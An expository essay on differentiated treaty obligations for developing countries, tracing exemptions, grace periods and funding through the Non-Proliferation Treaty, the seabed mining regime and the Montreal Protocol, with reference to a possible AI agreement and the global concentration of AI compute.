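# Differentiated Obligations for Developing Countries as a Route to Universal Participation, from the Ozone Treaty to AI

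## Why treaties give different countries different duties

Differentiated obligations are treaty duties that differ between groups of countries in content, timing or funding. Governments use them mostly in agreements on problems that cross borders, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, the loss of the ozone layer and climate change, when poorer states would refuse the terms that richer states accept. The usual aim is universal participation, meaning that all or nearly all states join the treaty, even if their duties differ. The practice grew with decolonisation, which brought many new states into the United Nations that were legally equal to the old ones but much poorer. Since 2023 diplomats and researchers have debated whether the same method could bring every country into an agreement on artificial intelligence, a technology whose most advanced forms only a few states can build.

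### Why one absent state matters

A limit that only some countries accept can push the activity into the others. Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, described how this happens with greenhouse gases. When some countries cut their emissions, carbon-heavy industries gain an advantage elsewhere, so production and emissions grow there. Economists call this trade leakage. More broadly, leakage is the movement of any restricted activity, such as making steel or training an AI model, to countries where the restriction does not apply. It undoes part of the cut and deters governments from joining. In the trade model of *Measures to enhance the effectiveness of international climate agreements*, leakage makes a treaty unattractive to join unless participation is full, though border charges on outsiders' goods can under some conditions sustain an agreement that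 includes every country.

When a large state stays out of a treaty, the terms also change for those who remain. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped the emissions of industrialised countries, Canada and Japan worried about leakage, the shift of emissions to countries without caps. They insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb as a condition of ratifying. Barrett observed that participation rose but the agreement's overall effect shrank.

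How much it matters that one country stays outside a treaty depends on the harm. Greenhouse gases add up across countries, so a small country outside a climate treaty makes little difference, while one more state with nuclear weapons matters a great deal. Those who fear that a single badly controlled AI system could cause a catastrophe think AI is more like nuclear weapons than greenhouse gases, so for them even a small country that hosts AI systems outside the rules is a problem.

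States that contribute little to a problem still care who writes the rules. When Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, where a few countries decide, many governments without a seat were angry. They wanted the matter left to the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. The debate ended without a resolution or a statement. AI governance has a similar imbalance. According to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are party to none of seven major international AI initiatives, a count first made by the UN's AI advisory body in 2024. Legitimacy also affects enforcement. Barrett warned that using harsh trade penalties to enforce an unfair climate treaty might only provoke a trade war, so governments that mean to punish outsiders need to offer terms those countries could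 reasonably accept.

### Why equal duties keep poorer states away

A state joins a treaty when its gains from joining, including payments and avoided penalties, are at least equal to its costs (the participation condition). For example, if compliance would cost a poor state 40 million dollars a year and spare it 10 million in harm, it will stay out unless the other states offer it at least 30 million a year in payments or avoided penalties. The benefit of other states' restraint does not count, because the state receives it whether or not it signs.

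Equal duties fail this test most often in poorer countries. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget, and the government may have more urgent problems than the harm the treaty addresses. An equal percentage cut also leaves the ratio between countries' emissions unchanged. If two countries that emit ten tonnes and one tonne per person each cut by a fifth, they will emit eight tonnes and 0.8 tonnes.

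Philippe Cullet's 2016 article *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law* explains differentiation in terms of equity and bargaining. Equal rules for very unequal states produce unfair results, and the legal order then loses its legitimacy with most countries. And when talks on the ozone layer and the climate began, neither was yet a pressing problem for the South, so the North had to offer terms that would persuade poorer states to join.

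In the 1992 Rio Declaration, the statement of principles from that year's UN environment conference, governments expressed this idea as states' "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR). They never agreed on why responsibilities should differ. Many developing countries see the difference as a debt that rich countries owe for past pollution. The United States stated for the record that it accepted no obligation or liability under the principle. This disagreement affects when differentiation should end, because a concession made to a country for being poor would end as it grew rich, but growth alone would not cancel a debt owed to it.

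In 2004 Christopher Stone, a legal scholar whom Cullet quotes, asked why, if rich countries ought to transfer wealth to poor ones, they should do it by excusing them from sound environmental standards instead of giving more aid. Cullet answers that the majority must see a legal order as legitimate, and that the stronger environmental results would not be achieved without differentiation. Stone's objection is strongest against exemptions and much weaker against a scheme that pays poor countries to meet the common standard, since the standard still applies to them.

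### Four forms of differentiation

An imaginary treaty against a toxic dye can illustrate the forms that recur in practice.

A treaty can exempt small or poor states from a limit if they fall below a threshold. *A state that makes less than 1,000 tonnes of the dye a year may carry on as before.* Negotiators can base the threshold on the activity, income or population, or they can list countries by name instead, as they did for Kyoto. The exemption is easy to grant, but dye-makers can then move to the exempt countries.

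A treaty can set the same rule for all countries but give some of them more time to comply. For example, rich states might have to stop making a dye in 2030, and the others in 2040. The extra time is called a grace period, and the best-known case is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987. Grace periods can be extended. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property gave the least developed countries until 2006 to comply, and members later moved the date to 2013 and then to 2021.

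Under paid compliance, all states have the same duty, but rich states cover poor states' costs. For example, every state might have to stop the restricted activity in 2030, while a fund paid for by rich states would buy new equipment for dye works in poor ones. Several treaties, including the Convention on Biological Diversity, acknowledge that developing countries cannot carry out their commitments unless developed countries deliver the finance and technology they pledged. Cullet found that various treaties had provided implementation aid fairly steadily, but that promises of technology transfer had largely not been kept.

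A treaty can let each government choose its own duties. *Each state announces how much less dye it will make and reports on its progress every five years.* The Paris Agreement on climate change uses this method, called self-differentiation. A milder version, which is older and very common, sets a single duty for all states but adds a clause such as "in accordance with its particular conditions and capabilities". Some lawyers dislike such clauses because they make the rule less binding.

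Negotiators can combine these forms, and their choice affects leakage. Delay and paid compliance bring every party to the same end point, while exemption and self-chosen duties may not.

### Participation, coverage and strictness

The number of parties is a poor measure of what a treaty does. Coverage is the share of the harmful activity that is under binding limits, and strictness is how much change those limits require. In the invented case below, 190 of the UN's 193 member states join a dye treaty.

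| Group | States | Share of world dye output | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with a limit | 40 | 25% | cut output by a fifth |
| Parties without a limit | 150 | 45% | none |
| States outside | 3 | 30% | none |

Participation is 98%. Coverage is 25%. The cut is a fifth of a quarter, or 5% of world output, and leakage then eats into it. If two fifths of the lost production reappears elsewhere, the world total falls by 3%:

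coverage × strictness × (1 − leakage rate) = 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.03

If six states that together made 80% of the dye accepted the same cut, world output would fall by 9.6% at the same rate of leakage. Factories would move to the 150 parties without a limit as readily as to the three states outside the treaty. Universal participation therefore stops leakage only if joining brings some duty that limits relocation, such as a ceiling on new production. A country that makes no dye gives up little by accepting such a ceiling.

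Barrett noted in 2008 that nearly every state belonged to the 1992 climate convention and that compliance was perfect, but that it required no party to reduce emissions. He argued that a climate treaty must attract participants, make them comply and still demand large cuts, and that efforts to strengthen one of these tend to weaken another. Stavins and Barrett, in *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, found that the treaty designs that would cut emissions most cheaply are unlikely to attract many states, while the designs that states would probably carry out cost far more than necessary.

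Every bargain of this kind, from the nuclear treaty of 1968 to the AI proposals of 2026, raises three questions. Do states join? Do the limits cover the activity? Do the leading states, those with most of the activity or the technology, stay in?

### Who counts as a developing country

International law has no general definition of a developing country. At the World Trade Organization, members declare themselves developing, and other members may contest the claim. The World Bank sorts economies by national income per head into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries, which it selects by income, health and education, and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. Cullet counted 48 in 2016, 34 of them in Africa; several countries, including Bhutan, have since left the list. Moving from lighter to heavier duties, or out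 of a favoured group, is called graduation, and negotiators on trade, health and the oceans have repeatedly fought over it.

The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, uses none of these tests. Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members. It usually negotiates with China as the Group of 77 and China (G77). Singapore and Qatar, both rich, are members alongside many of the world's poorest countries.

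Critics of differentiation object that a plain North–South line puts large economies in the same class as small, very poor states. Cullet proposes choosing beneficiaries by indicators close to the subject of the treaty. For AI that would mean capability, which differs sharply across the South. *The Differentiated Global South*, by Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai, separates most African Union members, which put development first, from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which balances among outside rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia form a third type that seeks technological and regulatory autonomy, and the Pacific and Caribbean islands work mainly through regional and multilateral bodies. Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on single issues rather than a united bloc. They think giving developing countries the means to evaluate models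 and obtain computing power is harder than getting them to sign.

### Where the computing power for AI lies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on clusters that can hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A frontier AI state hosts both the companies that develop frontier models and the computing power, or compute, to train them. The United States clearly qualifies, and China comes closest after it.

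World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Researchers have mapped it in several ways. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate where the chips ended up. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventoried data centres and measured their electrical capacity. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at the University of Oxford counted the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) where nine large providers rent out AI chips, as reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

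| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of large AI clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI data-centre capacity planned for 2030 (Xie and colleagues) | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2025 (ITPro) | 20% | 17% | 64% |

The last row looks so different because the Oxford team counted regions regardless of size, but it is useful for showing where they are. The 132 regions were in 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had hardware suited to training models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Xie and colleagues relied on public evidence, which may understate capacity in countries that disclose little, perhaps including China.

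Poorer countries have very little of the world's data centre capacity. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to many customers, while low-income countries had less than 0.1%. Africa had about 256 data centres of any kind, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom, according to industry listings in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026).

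Countries also don't necessarily control the AI compute located on their territory. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, American operators accounted for 48% of the investment. The US government could therefore exert control over many machines abroad through their owners. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations.

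Because compute is this concentrated, limits on a handful of states could cover most of it, at least at first. But compute can move to other countries. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls; the middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Builders are also planning very large sites in G77 countries. Epoch AI listed a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030. Xie and colleagues projected that the electricity use of AI data centres would rise about eightfold in Malaysia and almost tenfold in India between 2024 and 2030.

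Coverage also depends on which activity a treaty treats as harmful. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading frontier companies. A limit on frontier training could therefore cover nearly all of that training and still leave out most of the world's AI chips.

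## Nuclear energy and the deep seabed, 1968 to 1994

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, sorts states by capability instead of income. A party is a nuclear-weapon state if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, so Japan has the same duties as Ghana. Several recent proposals for an AI treaty borrow this division.

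In 1982 negotiators finished the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI would have made the few countries able to mine the deep ocean floor share technology and revenue with the rest. Both this treaty and the nuclear treaty exchanged limits for benefits, but Part XI put the strictest limits on countries that had the technology, rather than on those without it as the nuclear treaty had.

### What each side accepted in the nuclear treaty

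Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state build them. They may keep their own, and the treaty does not limit how many. Under Article II, all other parties agree not to build or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no one diverts uranium or plutonium from peaceful nuclear work to weapons. The five have no such duty, though each lets the agency inspect some civilian sites.

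In return, the non-nuclear states received two promises. Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with regard for the needs of developing countries. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or target and does not provide for inspections. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring these negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, but it gave no deadline.

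The UN counts 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four UN member states never joined: India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but the UN still counts it as a party because the other members never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. France and China joined only in 1992, although the treaty let them keep their arsenals.

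Most non-nuclear states gave up little by joining, because they had no plans to build a bomb. Others had a nuclear-armed ally that had promised to defend them. Neighbours' restraint also mattered more than it does in a climate treaty, because a country may give up the bomb only if its rival next door does too. Argentina and Brazil set up joint inspections of each other's nuclear sites in 1991, then joined the treaty in 1995 and 1998 respectively.

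Suppliers also gave states a material reason to join the treaty by making peaceful nuclear technology harder to get without accepting inspections. The United States decided in 1978 to export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards at all their nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992. The group weakened this incentive in 2008 by exempting India, which could then buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

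### Whether peaceful technology helped countries build weapons

The benefit promised in Article IV may undermine the limit in Article II. Training and reactors give a country skills that it could use in a weapons programme, and some reactors produce plutonium suitable for bombs. A government that later feels threatened could then build a bomb more cheaply.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this idea with more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann also studied the Indian and Pakistani programmes and concluded that "proliferation-proof"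 assistance does not exist.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the technical aid that the IAEA gives its member states, which is closer to what the treaty itself promised. It found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (making reactor fuel and handling it after use) were statistically more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

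These results do not show that the NPT's bargain spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's data start two decades before the treaty took effect, and some of the assistance went to countries that never joined. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in the 1950s. Governments already interested in weapons may also have sought more civilian nuclear assistance, which would produce the same correlation.

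Other scholars disputed which kinds of help matter. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig's book of that year, *Exporting the Bomb*, linked proliferation more narrowly to transfers of bomb designs and of the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

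Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors instead of assistance in general. Yearly data for each country from 1954 to 2000 show how often countries started to pursue nuclear weapons.

| Country's situation in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
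| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |

In the lower pair of rows, the risk is more than twice as high with a reactor built or on the way, which seems to support the usual fear. But countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, and most of the difference disappeared when Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity. In all nine statistical models, the estimated effect of energy programmes was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and seven of the estimates were negative. Reactors also made little difference for countries already seeking a bomb, since four of nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of eight without one.

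The percentages in the table imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in 47 years. With so few cases, the models could easily miss a moderate effect, and Miller acknowledges their limited statistical power. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one.

Miller attributes the findings to the political effects of nuclear energy. Reactors bring in foreign suppliers and inspectors and give intelligence agencies something to watch, so a secret weapons programme is easier to detect. They also make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because a country that imports its fuel risks losing it if it pursues a bomb. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. By contrast, Iraq, a party to the treaty with no power programme, acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed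 in the 1980s.

Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They could gain knowledge from those agreements without becoming dependent on imported fuel, and a supplier cannot take back training. A benefit of this kind seems safest when the supplier can still withhold it later and when it makes the recipient's activities easier to see.

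### The disarmament grievance and the 2026 conference

Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain under Article VI. World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in 2025, but most of the cuts came through separate dealings between Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

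The non-nuclear states have lost some of their leverage too. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, so the nuclear powers no longer need the others' votes to renew it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The parties review the NPT about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the latest attempt failed in New York on 22 May after four weeks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward. One important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association's magazine that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence.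 Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues more narrowly that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, so future ones should not focus on such issues.

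The record supports Goodman on the immediate causes, since disputes over disarmament alone did not cause any of the three conferences to fail. But Iran's complaint is about the terms of the bargain. Iran accepted inspections as a non-nuclear state, and two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, then bombed the inspected sites. The United States and others say Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

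### Part XI and the mining of the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on the deep ocean floor, much of it beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that this part of the seabed be the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries feared that companies from a few industrial states would otherwise take the best sites. The idea became the basis of Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and governments argued over it again while negotiating the 2023 high seas treaty.

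Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. It also created the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run on behalf of all parties. A private or state miner first had to survey an area large enough for two mines. The Authority would then choose half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the miner could apply to work the other half.

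The miner also had to offer its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. This duty ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Developing countries working a reserved site could claim the technology on the same terms.

To protect countries that mined the same metals on land, negotiators also capped seabed output for an interim period of up to 25 years. The cap allowed seabed miners to supply the growth in world nickel demand over about five years before the first mine opened, plus 60% of the growth after that. If annual demand grew by 50,000 tonnes in those five years and by another 100,000 tonnes afterwards, all seabed mines together could produce up to 110,000 tonnes of nickel a year.

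The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan objected to the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and a rule that would let three quarters of the parties amend the mining system for everyone. Industrial states would also have had to finance much of the first mine of the Enterprise, which would compete with their own companies.

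Governments could not accept the rest of the convention and opt out of Part XI, because the convention allows almost no reservations. But the United States could get most of what it wanted from the treaty without ratifying it. Congress had passed a law in 1980 that let American companies explore the deep seabed under national licences, and several allies passed similar laws. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea as long as other states did.

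By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later. Nearly all came from developing countries, and Iceland was the only Western industrial state to ratify. The limits on seabed mining would therefore have bound almost none of the countries able to do it. The parties would also have had to pay for the Authority without the largest contributors to the UN budget. Metal prices had been low for years and commercial mining looked distant, so developing countries had less to lose by making concessions.

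The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on Part XI in 1990. They led to the 1994 Agreement, which formally "implemented" Part XI but in effect rewrote it.

| Subject | 1982 terms | Terms after the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must offer it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy an equivalent | Purchase on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Output | Ceiling based on nickel demand | No ceiling; limits on subsidies |
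| The Enterprise's first mine | Parties must finance it | No duty to finance it; joint ventures at first |
| Changing the mining system | Three quarters of a review conference's members can start an amendment that binds all | Special review procedure dropped |
| Annual fixed fee | 1 million dollars from the start of a contract | Payable only once commercial production starts |

The Agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's Council if it joined, and allowed small groups of major consumers or investors to block the Council's decisions. It kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and revenue sharing.

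Industrial countries then ratified quickly. Germany joined in 1994, Italy in 1995, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The number of parties more than doubled by the end of the decade and later reached about 170. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on ratification.

### Why the two bargains ended differently

The leading states stayed in the nuclear treaty because it let them keep their weapons. Its burdens fell on countries that mostly had no bomb to give up, and the rewards for those countries were partly vague and partly under the suppliers' control. Article VI was easy for the nuclear powers to sign because it required no specific cuts by a specific date, but that vagueness has also sustained the grievance of the countries without weapons.

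Part XI gave developing countries much more definite benefits than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, but the states that would have had to provide them could refuse. Comparing the two is not a clean test of treaty design, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pressed their allies to join, whereas no comparable danger pushed industrial states to accept limits on seabed mining. Leading states accept a limit they already want far more readily than one they see as a transfer of wealth.

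Cutting the benefits did not persuade the United States to join either. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law for mining in international waters, outside the Authority's system. Commercial mining had not begun, so developing countries had received nothing from the revenue-sharing they had kept in 1994.

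## The Montreal Protocol adds a delay and then a fund, 1987 to 1992

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to "appropriate" but unspecified measures. The Montreal Protocol added limits on CFCs in 1987.

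Companies in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union made most of the world's CFCs. Industrial states had rejected the seabed mining rules partly to protect their companies, but on ozone some companies wanted a treaty. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that American producers expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Firms developing substitutes also stood to gain customers abroad.

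Developing countries used small amounts of CFCs, but their use could grow quickly. In June 1990 Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told a meeting in London that the treaty's 60 parties accounted for over 90% of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) also records his warning that a hundred UN members had yet to join, including two industrialising countries with over a third of the world's people. He meant China and India, which together had almost two billion people. If each person had come to use 0.3 kg of CFCs a year, the two countries would have used nearly 600,000 tonnes, compared with about a million tonnes used worldwide in 1986.

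### The terms for developing countries in 1987

The treaty text, which Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

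Article 5 let a developing country meet each limit ten years late if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person when it joined, or fell below that level within the treaty's first ten years. Countries that qualified are called Article 5 countries. They had to stay under 0.3 kg per person during the delay, and a developing country that used more had to follow the industrial countries' schedule.

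After the delay, an Article 5 country would make its cuts from a baseline of its average annual consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. For example, a country of 50 million people that used 5,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1990 and averaged 10,000 tonnes a year in 1995 to 1997 would have a baseline of 10,000 tonnes, since the per-person limit would be 15,000 tonnes.

- Its ceiling during the delay was 50 million × 0.3 kg = 15,000 tonnes a year.
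- Its baseline was 10,000 tonnes, since that is below 15,000.
- It could use 10,000 tonnes a year from July 1999, 8,000 from July 2003 and 5,000 from July 2008.

After two decades the country would be back at its 1990 level. If it had raised its use to 15,000 tonnes by 1995, its final limit would have been 7,500 tonnes, 50 percent more than it used in 1990. The baseline therefore rewarded countries for using more CFCs before the cuts began.

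Developing countries also worried about supply, because most of them imported their CFCs from the industrial countries that were about to cut production. The treaty let producers exceed their production limits by 10% of their 1986 output, and later by 15%, partly to meet Article 5 countries' "basic domestic needs".

The promises of help were much vaguer. Parties promised to "facilitate access" to safer substances and technology for developing countries, and to facilitate aid, credits and insurance for using them. The 1987 text did not set an amount, create a fund or specify which countries would pay.

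### The ban on trade with non-parties

Article 4 restricted trade between parties and states outside the treaty. Every party had to stop importing CFCs and the other controlled chemicals from non-parties by the start of 1990, a year after the treaty entered into force. From 1993, Article 5 countries could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. For example, a country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party would have to count all 100 against its consumption limit.

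The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and then stop importing those products from non-parties. The list they adopted in 1991 included refrigerators, air conditioners and most aerosols, and the ban took effect in 1993. The 1987 text did not ban imports of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronic parts cleaned with them. It only required parties to decide within five years whether such a ban was feasible. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies or aid for exporting equipment for making CFCs.

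A non-party could escape these restrictions if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying with the treaty's limits and had reported its data. But it had to meet the industrial countries' limits, because a developing country could get the ten-year delay only by joining.

In 1990 the parties tightened the article by replacing the accounting penalty with a ban, from 1993, on all exports of the original chemicals to non-parties. They also decided that a state would count as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it had not accepted. A government that had joined on the easier terms of 1987 could therefore no longer trade freely in chemicals added later unless it accepted the limits on them.

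### Why China and India stayed out

China took part in the Montreal conference, while India sent only observers, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). Neither signed the treaty. Only 31 countries and the European Economic Community attended the first meeting of the parties, in Helsinki in May 1989, as parties, and 51 countries came as observers (United Nations, 1989).

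The 0.3 kg ceiling would not have constrained China or India for years, since both used less than a tenth of a kilogram per person. The later requirements were harder to accept, because the two countries would have to stop expanding their CFC use in 1999, when many of their households would still lack a refrigerator, and switch to substitutes that Western companies were developing and patenting. The trade ban was also a weaker threat to them than to small importers, because both made their own CFCs and had large home markets.

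The treaty also allowed richer countries more CFCs per person. A country that used 1 kg per person in 1986 could still use 0.5 kg after its final cut, while a developing country that had reached the 0.3 kg ceiling would end with 0.15 kg. At the London meeting in 1990, a delegate from a developing country complained that these countries had to keep their CFC production and use 70% below that of developed countries, and that CFC quotas on national industries meant turning investors away.

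In 1989 China proposed an international fund that industrial countries would pay for. China and India both attended a working group on finance in Nairobi that August, though neither was a party to the Protocol. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the session records the competing demands without attributing them to particular countries. Some delegations wanted a trust fund to which developed countries would be legally obliged to contribute. Others proposed that companies supply the substitute technology without profit. Several governments preferred to use existing aid agencies, or wanted country studies first because they did not know how much the change would cost. Developing countries answered that the fund could not wait for exact figures, and the group agreed to work on the fund and the studies at the same time.

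The delegations largely agreed that only parties should receive the money. One warned that refusing help to non-parties that wanted to give up CFCs might be counterproductive. The chairman, Ilkka Ristimaki of Finland, summed up the aid's purposes as compensating countries for the extra cost of switching and giving them an incentive to join.

Donors also feared setting a precedent. Tolba had told the Nairobi session that an ozone fund would probably be a blueprint for financing action on greenhouse gases. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the London meeting. At that meeting a "major potential contributor", unnamed in UNEP's report, agreed to pay on condition that the fund created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations. The final text accordingly states that the arrangement is "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues.

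### What the London Amendment added

The parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 and agreed to end CFC use. Industrial countries would cut consumption to 50% of the 1986 level in 1995 and 15% in 1997, and stop in 2000. Article 5 countries kept their ten-year delay, so they had to stop in 2010. For the imaginary country of 50 million people, the change looked like this.

| Period | Yearly limit, 1987 terms | Yearly limit, London terms |
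|---|---|---|
| Until June 1999 | 15,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| July 1999 to June 2003 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| July 2003 to 2004 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 2005 and 2006 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 2007 to June 2008 | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| July 2008 to 2009 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| From 2010 | 5,000 | 0 |

Developing countries received a fund along with a much heavier duty. The 1987 treaty required them only to halve their use of CFCs, which they might have managed by giving up spray cans and plugging leaks. To stop entirely, they would have to rebuild every factory that made or used CFCs.

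UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* sets out a new Article 10, which required parties other than Article 5 countries to finance a Multilateral Fund. The fund and any related bilateral aid had to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries' compliance, meaning the extra costs of complying compared with carrying on as before. The money had to be additional to other aid. An appendix listed eligible costs, including converting or replacing factories, retraining workers, buying patents and designs, and paying more for substitutes during a transition period. The Nairobi group had left open whether to compensate for lost jobs, and the London list does not include them.

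Suppose a refrigerator factory that is giving up CFCs spends 2 million dollars on new equipment and training. Its replacement coolant costs 300,000 dollars a year more than CFCs, and the fund agrees to cover two years of that difference. If the new process also saves 100,000 dollars over those years, the incremental cost is 2 million + 600,000 − 100,000 = 2.5 million dollars. The fund's rules favoured the most cost-effective option and took such savings into account case by case. A cost had to be "agreed" before the fund would pay it.

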